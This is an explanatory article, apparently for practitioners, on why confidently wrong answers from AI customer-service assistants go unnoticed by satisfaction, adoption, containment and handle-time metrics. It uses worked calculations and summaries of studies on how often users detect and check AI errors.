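# Why confident but wrong AI answers escape satisfaction, adoption and handle-time metrics, and how to measure them

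## What satisfaction, adoption and handle time measure

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or drafts text in ordinary language, usually using a large language model, which learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Companies and public bodies put assistants on their websites to answer customers directly, and give them to support staff to suggest replies. They mostly judge whether an assistant is worth keeping by measures that customer service departments already collected when people did all the answering: how satisfied customers were, how many people use the tool, how long a case takes and how often a human has to step in. These measures cost little to collect and are available every day, but none of them involves comparing an answer with the correct one.

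In an invented example, a customer asks an online shoe shop's chatbot how long she has to return boots she bought in a sale. The chatbot replies that she can return sale items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, but the shop's limit for sale items is 14 days. She thanks the chatbot, closes the chat and posts the boots back on day 20. On day 26 the shop refuses the refund.

The 14-day rule is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the assistant and of what the customer thinks of it. Someone has to establish it, here by reading the policy in force on the day of purchase, and that work is a large part of why accuracy costs more to measure than satisfaction. The 30-day claim is a material error, a false or missing statement that could change what the user does. Getting the colour of the boots wrong would also be an error, but not a material one. Leaving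 out a condition can be as material as inventing one. The 30-day claim is also an undetected error, because nobody notices it before the scores for the conversation are in.

### Where each number comes from, and when

The satisfaction score, or CSAT, is the share of surveyed users who rate an interaction as satisfactory. Finn and Downie's explainer for IBM, *What is CSAT and how to calculate it?*, describes the usual method, which counts ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as satisfied. Some products report an average under nearly the same name. In Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the guide to the dashboard of its chatbot-building tool Copilot Studio, the satisfaction score is the mean rating out of 5. The two methods can rank the same two sets of ratings in opposite orders. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 give 80% satisfied and a mean of 3.4, while ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3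 give 60% satisfied and a mean of 4.2.

Satisfaction data come only from customers who answer the survey. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied support chats at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where customers rated about 15% of them. Fin's *Inconvenient truths about how we measure Customer Service* puts the usual figure at 10%, though Fin sells an AI-generated score as a remedy for the survey's failings. Finn and Downie add that people answer more readily after an exceptionally good or bad experience, which pulls the results toward the extremes. The boots customer had a pleasant, forgettable chat. If she rates it at all, she does so within minutes and probably gives it a 5. When she is angry on day 26, she may well give a 1, but she will be rating the conversation in which a member of staff correctly refuses the refund.

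A thumbs-up rate is the share of thumbs ratings that are positive. Users rate individual responses, so one conversation can have several ratings. They typically click after reading an answer and before acting on it.

Adoption measures how many eligible people use a tool and how often they return. The data come from software logs, so they don't depend on people answering a survey. In its adoption report for the Copilot office assistant, Microsoft counts a person as active if they used it at least once in the chosen period, which is six months by default. An administrator can tighten this to one active day every four weeks or every week, but a single action is enough to make a day active. The software logs each action when the person takes it, before anyone could know whether the answer was right. Someone who rephrases a question three times because the replies made no sense adds three actions.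 Return visits are more informative, since people tend to stop using tools that visibly fail them, but the boots customer has no reason to stop until day 26.

Handle time is the average staff time spent per interaction. Genesys, a call-centre software maker, calculates it in its glossary entry *average handle time (AHT)* by adding talk time, hold time and after-call work (plus dialling and connecting time for outbound calls) and dividing the total by the number of interactions handled. The system finalises the figure when the agent finishes the after-call work, and if the customer calls again the next week, it counts that call as a new interaction. Two four-minute calls about one problem therefore take eight minutes of staff time, but their average handle time is four minutes.

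Containment is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human. Google Cloud's *virtual agent platform* shows its complement, the escalation rate, which is the share that go to a human agent. Either rate can be computed from the conversation log once the session closes. Containment becomes misleading when a firm counts contained conversations as resolved. *Your AI dashboards are lying to you*, a customer service trade article from CX Network, describes a chatbot that answers a billing question instantly but wrongly. The customer never reaches a person, and the system logs a success.

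Microsoft separates sessions that a user confirmed as successful from those it calls "Resolved implied". For assistants in its generative mode, a session falls into the implied category when it times out with no step still waiting for the user's input. A customer who leaves happy therefore counts whether or not the answer was correct. Rules like this can also affect billing. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the forum user bosbeest complained to Intercom, which makes the Fin assistant. A reply, apparently from Intercom's staff, said that the company bills a conversation as a resolution when the user gets an answer and does not ask for further help. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on the same forum, another user adds that even a customer who confirms a resolution may find out later that it was wrong.

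Some dashboards now include something closer to a quality check. Copilot Studio takes a sample of answered questions and has an AI model grade the answers for completeness, relevance and groundedness (roughly, whether an answer is based on the source documents). This check is useful, but a grounded answer can still be false if the source is out of date, such as a returns page that a shop forgot to update.

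### Fluency and three kinds of confidence

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) gives the example of a model that often encounters "yellow" near "banana" and learns the link without anyone explaining it. In the same way, a model whose training text includes thousands of shop policies learns that a sentence about returns usually contains a number of days, often 30. The sentence it produces will be grammatical and sound like a returns policy, but predicting likely words does not by itself involve checking whether a particular shop allows 30 days on sale items. Developers reduce such errors with further training and by having the assistant look up the firm's own documents first. But an assistant that finds the rule for full-price shoes and applies it to sale boots will write an equally fluent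 sentence, and the wording will not reveal the error.

"Confidence" can mean the wording of an answer, a number inside the model or how sure the user feels, and people discussing AI errors often switch between these meanings.

A confident error is a material error stated without any sign of doubt, regardless of what was going on inside the model. Confidence is judged by the wording because anyone can read it. For example, "You have 30 days" is confident, unlike "I think it is 30 days, but check the terms for sale items."

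The model's internal probability is the number it assigns to each possible next word. When it reaches the number of days, it might give "30" a probability of 0.55 and "14" a probability of 0.40, and then print "30". The customer doesn't see how close the two probabilities were. The 0.55 is also not the probability that the answer is true, because it applies to a word rather than a claim. A model can divide its probability between "30 days" and "a month" even though both make the same claim.

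The user's belief that the answer is right depends partly on the wording and partly on what she already knows and how much she trusts the shop. A customer who had returned sale shoes there before might have doubted even a flat "30 days". An analyst can learn about this belief only by asking her or watching what she does. This is the kind of confidence that a satisfaction rating follows most closely. She gives the 5 because she believes she has 30 days. Checking whether any of these kinds of confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right, requires ground truth.

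### A field study of AI in customer support

Researchers also rely on the standard metrics. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of AI in customer support, used data from 5,172 support agents at a large firm that sells business software to small American companies. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies during live chats and offered links to technical documentation. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

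The firm gave agents access a few at a time, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. This let the economists use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each agent's performance after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. Managers decided who went first, which could make the tool look more effective than it was if they favoured their best people. When the economists replaced each agent's own access date with the date the first person on their team got access, the estimated gain in cases resolved was larger.

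| Outcome | Source of the figure | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per hour | Chat counts and the firm's resolution score | Up 0.30 from 1.97 (15%) |
| Handle time | Start and end times of chats | Down 3.7 minutes from 43 (8.5%) |
| Share of chats resolved | The firm's resolution score | Up 1.3 points from 82%, not significant |
| Net promoter score (customers who would recommend the agent, minus those who would not) | Survey of randomly chosen customers | Practically none, from 80 |
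| Tone of customers' messages, from −1 to 1 | A language model that scores sentiment | Up 0.18, half a standard deviation |
| Requests for a manager | Chat records | Down almost 25% from about 6% of chats |

No outcome in the study compares what agents told customers with the correct answer. The closest is the resolution score, which the firm computed with an algorithm that used the text of the chat and the customer's later dealings with the company. This is better than counting silence as success, because a customer who comes back can lower the score. But a customer who believes a wrong answer and has not yet been harmed by it does not come back. This matters here because payroll and taxes were the most common topic, and a payroll tax mistake can go unnoticed until a filing deadline. The economists had people read samples of 100 conversations to validate a language model's scores for fluent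 English and its sorting of chats into topics, not to check the agents' answers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the tool made no suggestion on topics where it had too little training data, and that every suggestion went through a human agent before it could reach the customer, so their results don't imply that the agents were spreading errors. The evidence for their productivity claim is good, but they didn't measure accuracy. The improvement in tone doesn't show that answers were accurate either, because the developers had trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies, and customers may like such replies whether or not the tax advice in them is right. The tool may have had a downside for the most skilled agents. Their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly after it arrived, yet they followed its suggestions more and more often.

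The measures diverged more clearly in an experiment at Alibaba, studied by Ni and colleagues. The company randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Over four weeks in early 2024, access shortened chats by 1.1% and the time taken to identify the customer's issue by 7.9%, and it raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of chats in which the customer returned with the same issue within three days, 38% in the data as a whole, did not change significantly. Repeat contact is a more objective measure than a rating, but a three-day window would still miss the boots case.

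### What the standard metrics are good for

Customers know best whether the assistant was rude and whether they understood the reply, so a satisfaction survey is a sensible way to find out. Handle time is the right measure for planning staff. From the gain in cases resolved, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the firm could handle the same volume with 12% fewer working hours. Adoption is decent evidence that people find a tool worth opening, at least when its use is optional. Escalations can reveal breakdowns quickly. Microsoft's dashboard separates escalations that follow a business rule, such as a transfer above a set amount, from those that happen because the assistant has failed at a task several times.

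These metrics can also reflect wrong answers when the customer is able to test them on the spot. For example, if a customer cannot log in and the assistant's advice to turn off caps lock doesn't work, she says so at once. The chat then takes longer, and she may ask for a person or leave a bad rating. A wrong answer about a refund deadline or a payroll tax has none of these effects, because she can't check it during the chat. How well good scores indicate accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions, especially on how many of the answers customers can check before the session closes.

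## A worked calculation of scores rising while accuracy falls

A short calculation is enough to show how an assistant can become less accurate while its satisfaction score, handle time and adoption all improve. Let e be the share of sent answers that contain a material error. Let d be the detection rate, which here means the share of those errors that customers notice before they answer the survey. H is the satisfaction score among customers who noticed nothing wrong, and L is the score among customers who noticed an error. Customers who notice an error make up ed of the total, so

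CSAT = (1 − ed)H + edL

and the share of answers with an error that the customer did not notice is

undetected errors = e(1 − d).

The formula for CSAT can also be written as H − ed(H − L), which shows that the error rate affects CSAT only through ed, the share of customers who notice an error. A team that watches only CSAT therefore can't tell whether errors have fallen or customers are noticing a smaller share of them.

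The formula assumes that customers who are misled without knowing it are as satisfied as customers who got the right answer. A little evidence for this comes from *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), which tested AI feedback on students' physics solutions. On one problem, nine students who received faulty feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and 27 who received correct feedback rated it at 4.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students, only a large difference would have been. A wrong answer may even please people more when it is better news, as "30 days" was compared with "14 days" in the boots example.

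### Two versions of one assistant

All the figures in this example are invented. A company handles 100,000 cases a month. An AI model drafts each reply, and staff may check the draft before sending it. The company replaces version A of the model with version B, which writes warmer, better organised and more confident replies. Customers like them more, but the replies are wrong more often, and customers are less likely to notice the errors.

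| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent answers with a material error (e) | 5% | 9% |
| Share of those errors that customers notice (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Satisfaction if they noticed nothing wrong (H) | 80% | 84% |
| Satisfaction if they noticed an error (L) | 20% | 20% |
| **CSAT** | **78.2%** | **82.8%** |
| Errors noticed per month | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| **Undetected errors per month** | **2,000** | **7,200** |

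Under version A, 3% of customers notice an error (5% × 60%), so CSAT is 0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 20% = 78.2%. Under version B, 1.8% notice one (9% × 20%), so CSAT is 0.982 × 84% + 0.018 × 20% = 82.8%. Wrong answers rise from 5,000 to 9,000 a month, but 1,200 fewer customers notice one.

Most of the rise in CSAT comes from the more pleasant writing. But if H had stayed at 80%, CSAT would still have risen slightly, to 78.9%, because fewer people noticed errors. With H at 84% and d at 20%, version B could give wrong answers in 45% of cases before its score fell to version A's level.

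Repeat contacts might not reveal the problem either. Only customers who notice an error write back about it, so if the same proportion of them do so under both versions, repeat contacts about errors fall by 40% when the company moves to version B. CX Network sensibly recommends reading containment alongside repeat contacts, but it treats rising containment with falling repeat contacts as a good sign.

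In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) produced a similar divergence on purpose. They ran a customer service agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, some of which they degraded, for example by capping the length of the agent's messages. AI-simulated customers asked for retail and airline tasks, and the researchers judged success mainly by whether the database ended up in the right state. Success fell from 66% of tasks in the good configurations to 5% in the degraded ones, while satisfaction ratings stayed nearly flat. One configuration cut the agent off after six steps, so it completed no tasks. Three people who read a sample of transcripts without knowing the outcomes rated satisfaction at 4.64 out of 7 for this configuration and 4.15 for the standard one, which completed 67% of its tasks.

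The raters were reading about someone else's order, whereas a real customer would probably find out that their order had never changed. An unfinished task is also not quite the same as a false statement. But the experiment shows that a conversation can read well even when the task was not completed.

### Handle time falls when staff stop checking

Suppose a case takes 6 minutes, plus 3 minutes if staff check the draft. Under version A, staff check 60% of drafts, so the average is 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.8 minutes. Under version B, they check 20%, and the average is 6.6 minutes. Handle time falls by 15%, which saves 2,000 staff hours a month, all from checks that staff no longer make.

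The model behind version B need not be worse than the one behind version A. Suppose that 11% of drafts contain a material error under both versions, that staff choose which drafts to check at random, and that a check catches ten errors out of eleven. If staff check 60% of drafts, the share of sent answers with an error is 11% × (1 − 0.6 × 10/11) = 5%. If they check 20%, it is 9%. The drop in checking would then explain the whole rise in errors. That catch rate is optimistic, though. If checks catch fewer errors, version B's drafts must also be somewhat worse to produce the same figures.

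Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some support to the idea that staff would check less because the drafts read better. It covers 9,830 conversations with the Claude assistant from one week in January 2026, of which 1,209 produced an "artifact" such as a document or a piece of code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that a finished look may discourage questions, but also that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks and that people may test the results elsewhere. The data can't separate these explanations.

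People may not check AI answers much even when asked to judge their accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for some assistants with less accurate references. The sample is too small to say much about differences between the assistants, but students rarely checked references from any of the nine.

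### What 2,000 survey replies contain

So far the calculation has used the satisfaction of all customers, but most never give a rating. Suppose 2% do, which is low for a customer survey but realistic for thumbs ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings on about 120 of 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant used inside Google. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) reports ratings on 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform. Only 9% of those ratings were 3 or lower out of 5.

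At a 2% response rate, the company receives 2,000 replies a month. If everyone is equally likely to reply, only 36 of the replies under version B come from people who noticed an error, down from 60 under version A. About 29 of the 36 are negative. About 314 other negative replies come from people who noticed no error and were unhappy for other reasons, such as a slow refund or a policy they disliked. Another 144 replies come from customers who received a wrong answer and don't know it, and about 121 of those are positive. The survey collects roughly four times as many favourable ratings from misled customers as unfavourable ones from customers who caught the mistake.

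Customers really are more satisfied. With 2,000 replies for each version, the 4.6-point rise in CSAT has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The errors stay hidden even if angry customers reply more often. Suppose that 10% of those who notice an error reply, compared with 2% of everyone else. Both scores fall, to 72.0% for version A and 78.6% for version B, but version B's lead grows from 4.6 to 6.7 points. Version A has more customers who noticed an error, so their extra replies lower its score more.

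A better response rate would not solve the problem either. If all 100,000 customers replied, CSAT under version B would still be 82.8%, and the 7,200 misled customers would still be rating what they believed had happened. Using a language model to estimate the satisfaction of customers who don't reply would not solve it either. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) did this for 8,880 support contacts at a consumer goods firm, where 6% of customers had left a rating. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the contacts with a rating and 2.91 across all of them. Hong and Potteiger's firm, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis. The method can find unhappy customers who don't reply, but it can't pick out a customer who thanks the assistant for a wrong deadline, because that transcript looks like any other satisfied customer's.

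### Adoption follows believed accuracy

People decide whether to use a tool again partly by how accurate they think it is. Someone who judges only by the errors they notice would estimate version A's accuracy at 97% when it is actually 95%, and version B's at 98.2% when it is actually 91%.

The difference grows with repeated use. If a customer asks ten questions and errors occur independently, the customer has a 26% chance of noticing at least one error under version A and a 17% chance under version B, so fewer regular users have a reason to leave. The chance of receiving at least one undetected error rises from 18% to 53%.

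An experiment supports the idea that trust depends on finding out about errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The experiment measured whether people took advice within one session, not whether they returned to a product the next month. Still, in the terms of the calculation, feedback raises d to nearly 1, and participants relied more on the accurate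 assistant only when they had that feedback.

Asking people whether they would come back doesn't solve this problem. In the sample of conversations that the three raters read for Bodhwani and colleagues, 57% had failed. Among the conversations that raters scored highly on whether they would return, 62% had failed. Whether people actually return is also only loosely related to how they feel about a tool. Nam and colleagues scored the sentiment of developers' messages over four weeks and found a correlation of 0.15 with whether those developers used the assistant in the next four weeks.

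Usage can also rise because people do notice that the results are bad. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug showed some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's executives had made share of all searches and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by the short-term figures.

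Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting monthly queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling, or fall because they have given up. The researchers therefore prefer sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. An assistant's message count has the same weakness as queries per session. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral.

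Sessions per user is a good remedy for Bing's problem because Bing's users could see that the results were poor. It would not help the company with version B, whose customers keep coming back because they have noticed so few of the wrong answers.

### When ratings do track accuracy

Customers can test the answer to a question like the login problem on the spot, so d is close to 1 and the argument above mostly doesn't apply. The table below shows how the result changes when customers notice the same share of errors under both versions. It includes a version B that is no more pleasant than version A (H = 80%), to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of style.

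| Detection rate (d) | CSAT, A | CSAT, B if H = 80% | CSAT, B with H = 84% | Undetected errors, A | Undetected errors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| 60% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| 100% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 0 | 0 |

When the two versions are equally pleasant, the less accurate one scores lower at any detection rate above zero, but the difference is hard to measure when the rate is low. At d = 100% the gap is 2.4 points, and a company would need about 5,000 replies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At d = 20% the gap is half a point, and the same test would need about 112,000 replies for each version. At 2,000 replies a month, testing one version after the other would take more than nine years.

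Even when customers notice every error, version B outscores version A by 78.2% to 77.0% because its writing is more pleasant. B's error rate would have to reach about 11% for the two scores to be equal. So a higher rating is good evidence of better accuracy only if customers notice nearly all errors before they rate and the versions are about equally pleasant to deal with.

The overall detection rate also depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose customers notice 90% of errors in login answers but only 15% of errors in answers about refund policy. Version A's 60% detection rate would then mean 3,000 login errors and 2,000 policy errors a month, and Version B's 20% would mean 600 login errors and 8,400 policy errors. The detection rate can therefore fall even if customers are just as attentive and the answers are no more persuasive. This could happen if a team fixed the errors customers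 complained about while other errors increased.

A company can't tell from ratings alone which situation it is in. Even if it knew H and L exactly, and could work out that 1.8% of its customers had noticed an error, the true error rate might be 1.8% with every error noticed, 9% with a fifth noticed, or 36% with one in twenty noticed. CSAT would be the same in all three cases, but the number of undetected errors a month would be zero, 7,200 or 34,200.

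## Checking whether users notice wrong answers

A company can estimate its detection rate by testing its own users, but not from ratings. Experiments on how people judge AI answers suggest what such a test is likely to find.

Some errors users recognise as they read, because they already know better or because something looks wrong. Others they find only by checking the answer against another source. Let k be the share of material errors that users recognise on reading, c the share of the remaining errors that they check, and s the share of those checks that reveal the error. Then

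d = k + (1 − k) × c × s.

If users recognise 10% of errors, check 25% of the rest and find the truth in 80% of those checks, d is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.28, or 28%. The customer with the sale boots didn't know the shop's rules and had no reason to doubt a plain answer, so she neither recognised the error nor checked the answer, even if the terms were only a click away.

### How often users check

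Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources. People may overstate how diligently they check, though. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study clicked on few references even when their task was to judge accuracy.

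A bigger problem is that c counts only checks of wrong answers. About 11% of the same 890 people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works for clumsy errors, but confident errors give no such signal, so these people will tend to miss them. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern.

Checking also takes time. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one person wrote. Another checked at first but stopped after coming to trust the answers. Stopping can be sensible. If a check takes three minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a user spends an hour checking for every error found. If only one answer in 40 is wrong, each error takes two hours to find. A more accurate assistant may therefore have a lower detection rate, because checking it is less worthwhile.

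In the chat logs studied for Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, users checked facts less often when Claude produced a finished artifact. They were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. These are correlations, and the logs don't record checks that users make in another browser tab or in their heads. Users who kept refining the output were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as users who didn't, but longer conversations also give people more chances to do so.

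### How well people judge an answer by reading it

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones without checking. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

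The researchers measured how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers did not get it from the models' explanations. On the exam questions, participants mostly erred by being too confident. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average.

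A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than the bare answer. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare answer, which is not a clear difference.

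Wording had a more useful effect. People were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not answer the exam questions any more accurately, because doubting an answer doesn't tell you the right one. Doubt is more useful to a customer who can look up the policy, since it may lead her to check.

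The models in this study are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Current assistants make far fewer errors on questions like these. The study can't show whether the errors that remain are easier or harder to spot.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked readers to rate their satisfaction with answers and judge the answers' accuracy. They took 150 questions from the telemedicine site HealthTap, generated answers with GPT-3, and had four physicians judge them. They classed 44% of the answers as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each read ten answers, some from the AI and some from doctors, without knowing which were which.

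| Type of answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Completeness and satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the accurate ones, and they were about as willing to follow the advice in either case. The satisfaction gap of about a quarter of a point suggests that the earlier calculation was roughly right to treat misled customers as satisfied, though misled customers may in practice give slightly lower ratings. The 13% figure is not quite a detection rate for material errors, because the low-accuracy group includes answers that physicians found doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The readers were also only imagining themselves as patients.

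### Citations and other cues

Citations should help users notice wrong answers because they make checking easier, but they can also make an answer look reliable to someone who never opens them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations in which people put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search. In about 12,000 of them, the user voted on which response was better. It also estimated how features of a response were related to winning the vote. A positive coefficient means that responses with more of a feature tended to win.

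The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so users did not appear to penalize answers for them.

These votes measure preference, not trust, and the relationship is correlational, so responses with many citations may have been better in other ways. Still, if voters had regularly opened the links, relevant citations should have had a clearer advantage. Miroyan and colleagues also found that longer responses tended to win, though the correlation was about half as strong for simple factual questions. Customers asking about a deadline may therefore be less impressed by length than people asking for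 an analysis.

There is less direct evidence about fluency. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they tended to confuse correctness with relevance and consistency. The study was largely interpretive and changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so it can't isolate the effect of fluent writing.

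Contradictions within an answer are easier to notice than factual errors, but the wrong answer about the boots had no contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people responded to whether an AI answer was consistent but much less to whether it was correct.

Precise details can be hard to judge too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained an error, typically a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. In two cases the user chose the response with the most mistakes. These examples show why such errors are easy to miss, but they don't show that precision itself makes people more trusting.

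### What changes when users learn the truth

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated how confident they were. In one question, they compared the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size. They got about half right.

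Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted its answer to the fifth question.

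| Experiment | People who received advice | Told the truth after each question? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure of the fifth answer | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure of the fifth answer | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and right | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
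| 4: AI adviser, participant confident | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, participant confident | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, 203 participants had a conversation and 217 saw a one-line hint instead. Far fewer of those who saw the hint changed their answers. Experiment 4 had 386 participants, including the people who played the human advisers.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. In experiment 2, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in experiment 3 was not significant either. With feedback, people relied much less on the bad adviser, although in experiment 1 most still followed it when unsure of their own answer.

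In experiment 3, the adviser's fifth answer was wrong in every group, and participants had started with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%. When feedback had confirmed an adviser's good record, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer after hearing its wrong one, compared with 38% without that feedback. Each group had only 39 to 61 people, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Feedback helps people spot a bad assistant, but it can also make them more likely to accept a good assistant's occasional errors.

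This affects what a company gains by making its assistant more accurate. Suppose errors fall from 10% to 5% of answers, and the share of errors that users detect falls from 62% to 33%. These detection rates are the shares of people who resisted the wrong answer in those two groups. Undetected errors would then fall only from 3.8% to 3.4% of answers. A real product is unlikely to match these figures, but halving its errors may not halve the number that users miss.

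People did notice some false advice without feedback. On the first four questions of experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them in conversation, it changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they seem to have judged each case separately, because by the fifth question they were no more wary of the adviser that had been wrong every time. In experiment 2, participants rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the other two, yet they followed all three equally.

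These percentages shouldn't be read as detection rates for a customer service assistant. The questions were puzzles with two possible answers, participants could not look anything up, and they had no financial reason to get the answers right. The AI was trying to persuade them, whereas an ordinary assistant usually gives a wrong answer without being asked to defend it. Most participants in the first three experiments were students of about 21 at one US university, and all five conversations took place in one session. Real feedback is less clear than a message giving the correct answer, and it may arrive weeks later, as it did for the boots customer.

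### Who catches more

People catch more errors when they know the subject well. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians rated as low accuracy the same kinds of answers that lay readers mostly called valid, although the physicians were looking for problems and their judgments defined accuracy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, an expert on Italian comics questioned the model until it made something up, and caught the error. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students spot obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. However, students can only report errors they eventually discovered, so their accounts probably overstate how often they catch errors.

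Jones and colleagues, working at a larger scale, pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI adviser would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer but were only 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Knowing the particular answer clearly helps, but it is far from complete protection.

Believing you know a subject seems to help much less. In the same experiments, people who rated their expertise higher gave more accurate answers at first but were no better at resisting the adviser. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and those who rated it below. Neither study compared working specialists with the general public, so these results don't contradict the evidence that specialists catch more errors.

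Companies should therefore measure detection rates separately for staff and customers. A refunds clerk who applies the 14-day rule every day will probably recognise the error about the boots, but most customers ask because they don't know the rule. Even the clerk may miss an error if it involves an unfamiliar exception or if there is little time to read the draft.

### Estimating the detection rate in your own product

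The basic test is to show users answers the company knows to be right or wrong, then ask how satisfied they are with each answer and whether they think it is accurate.

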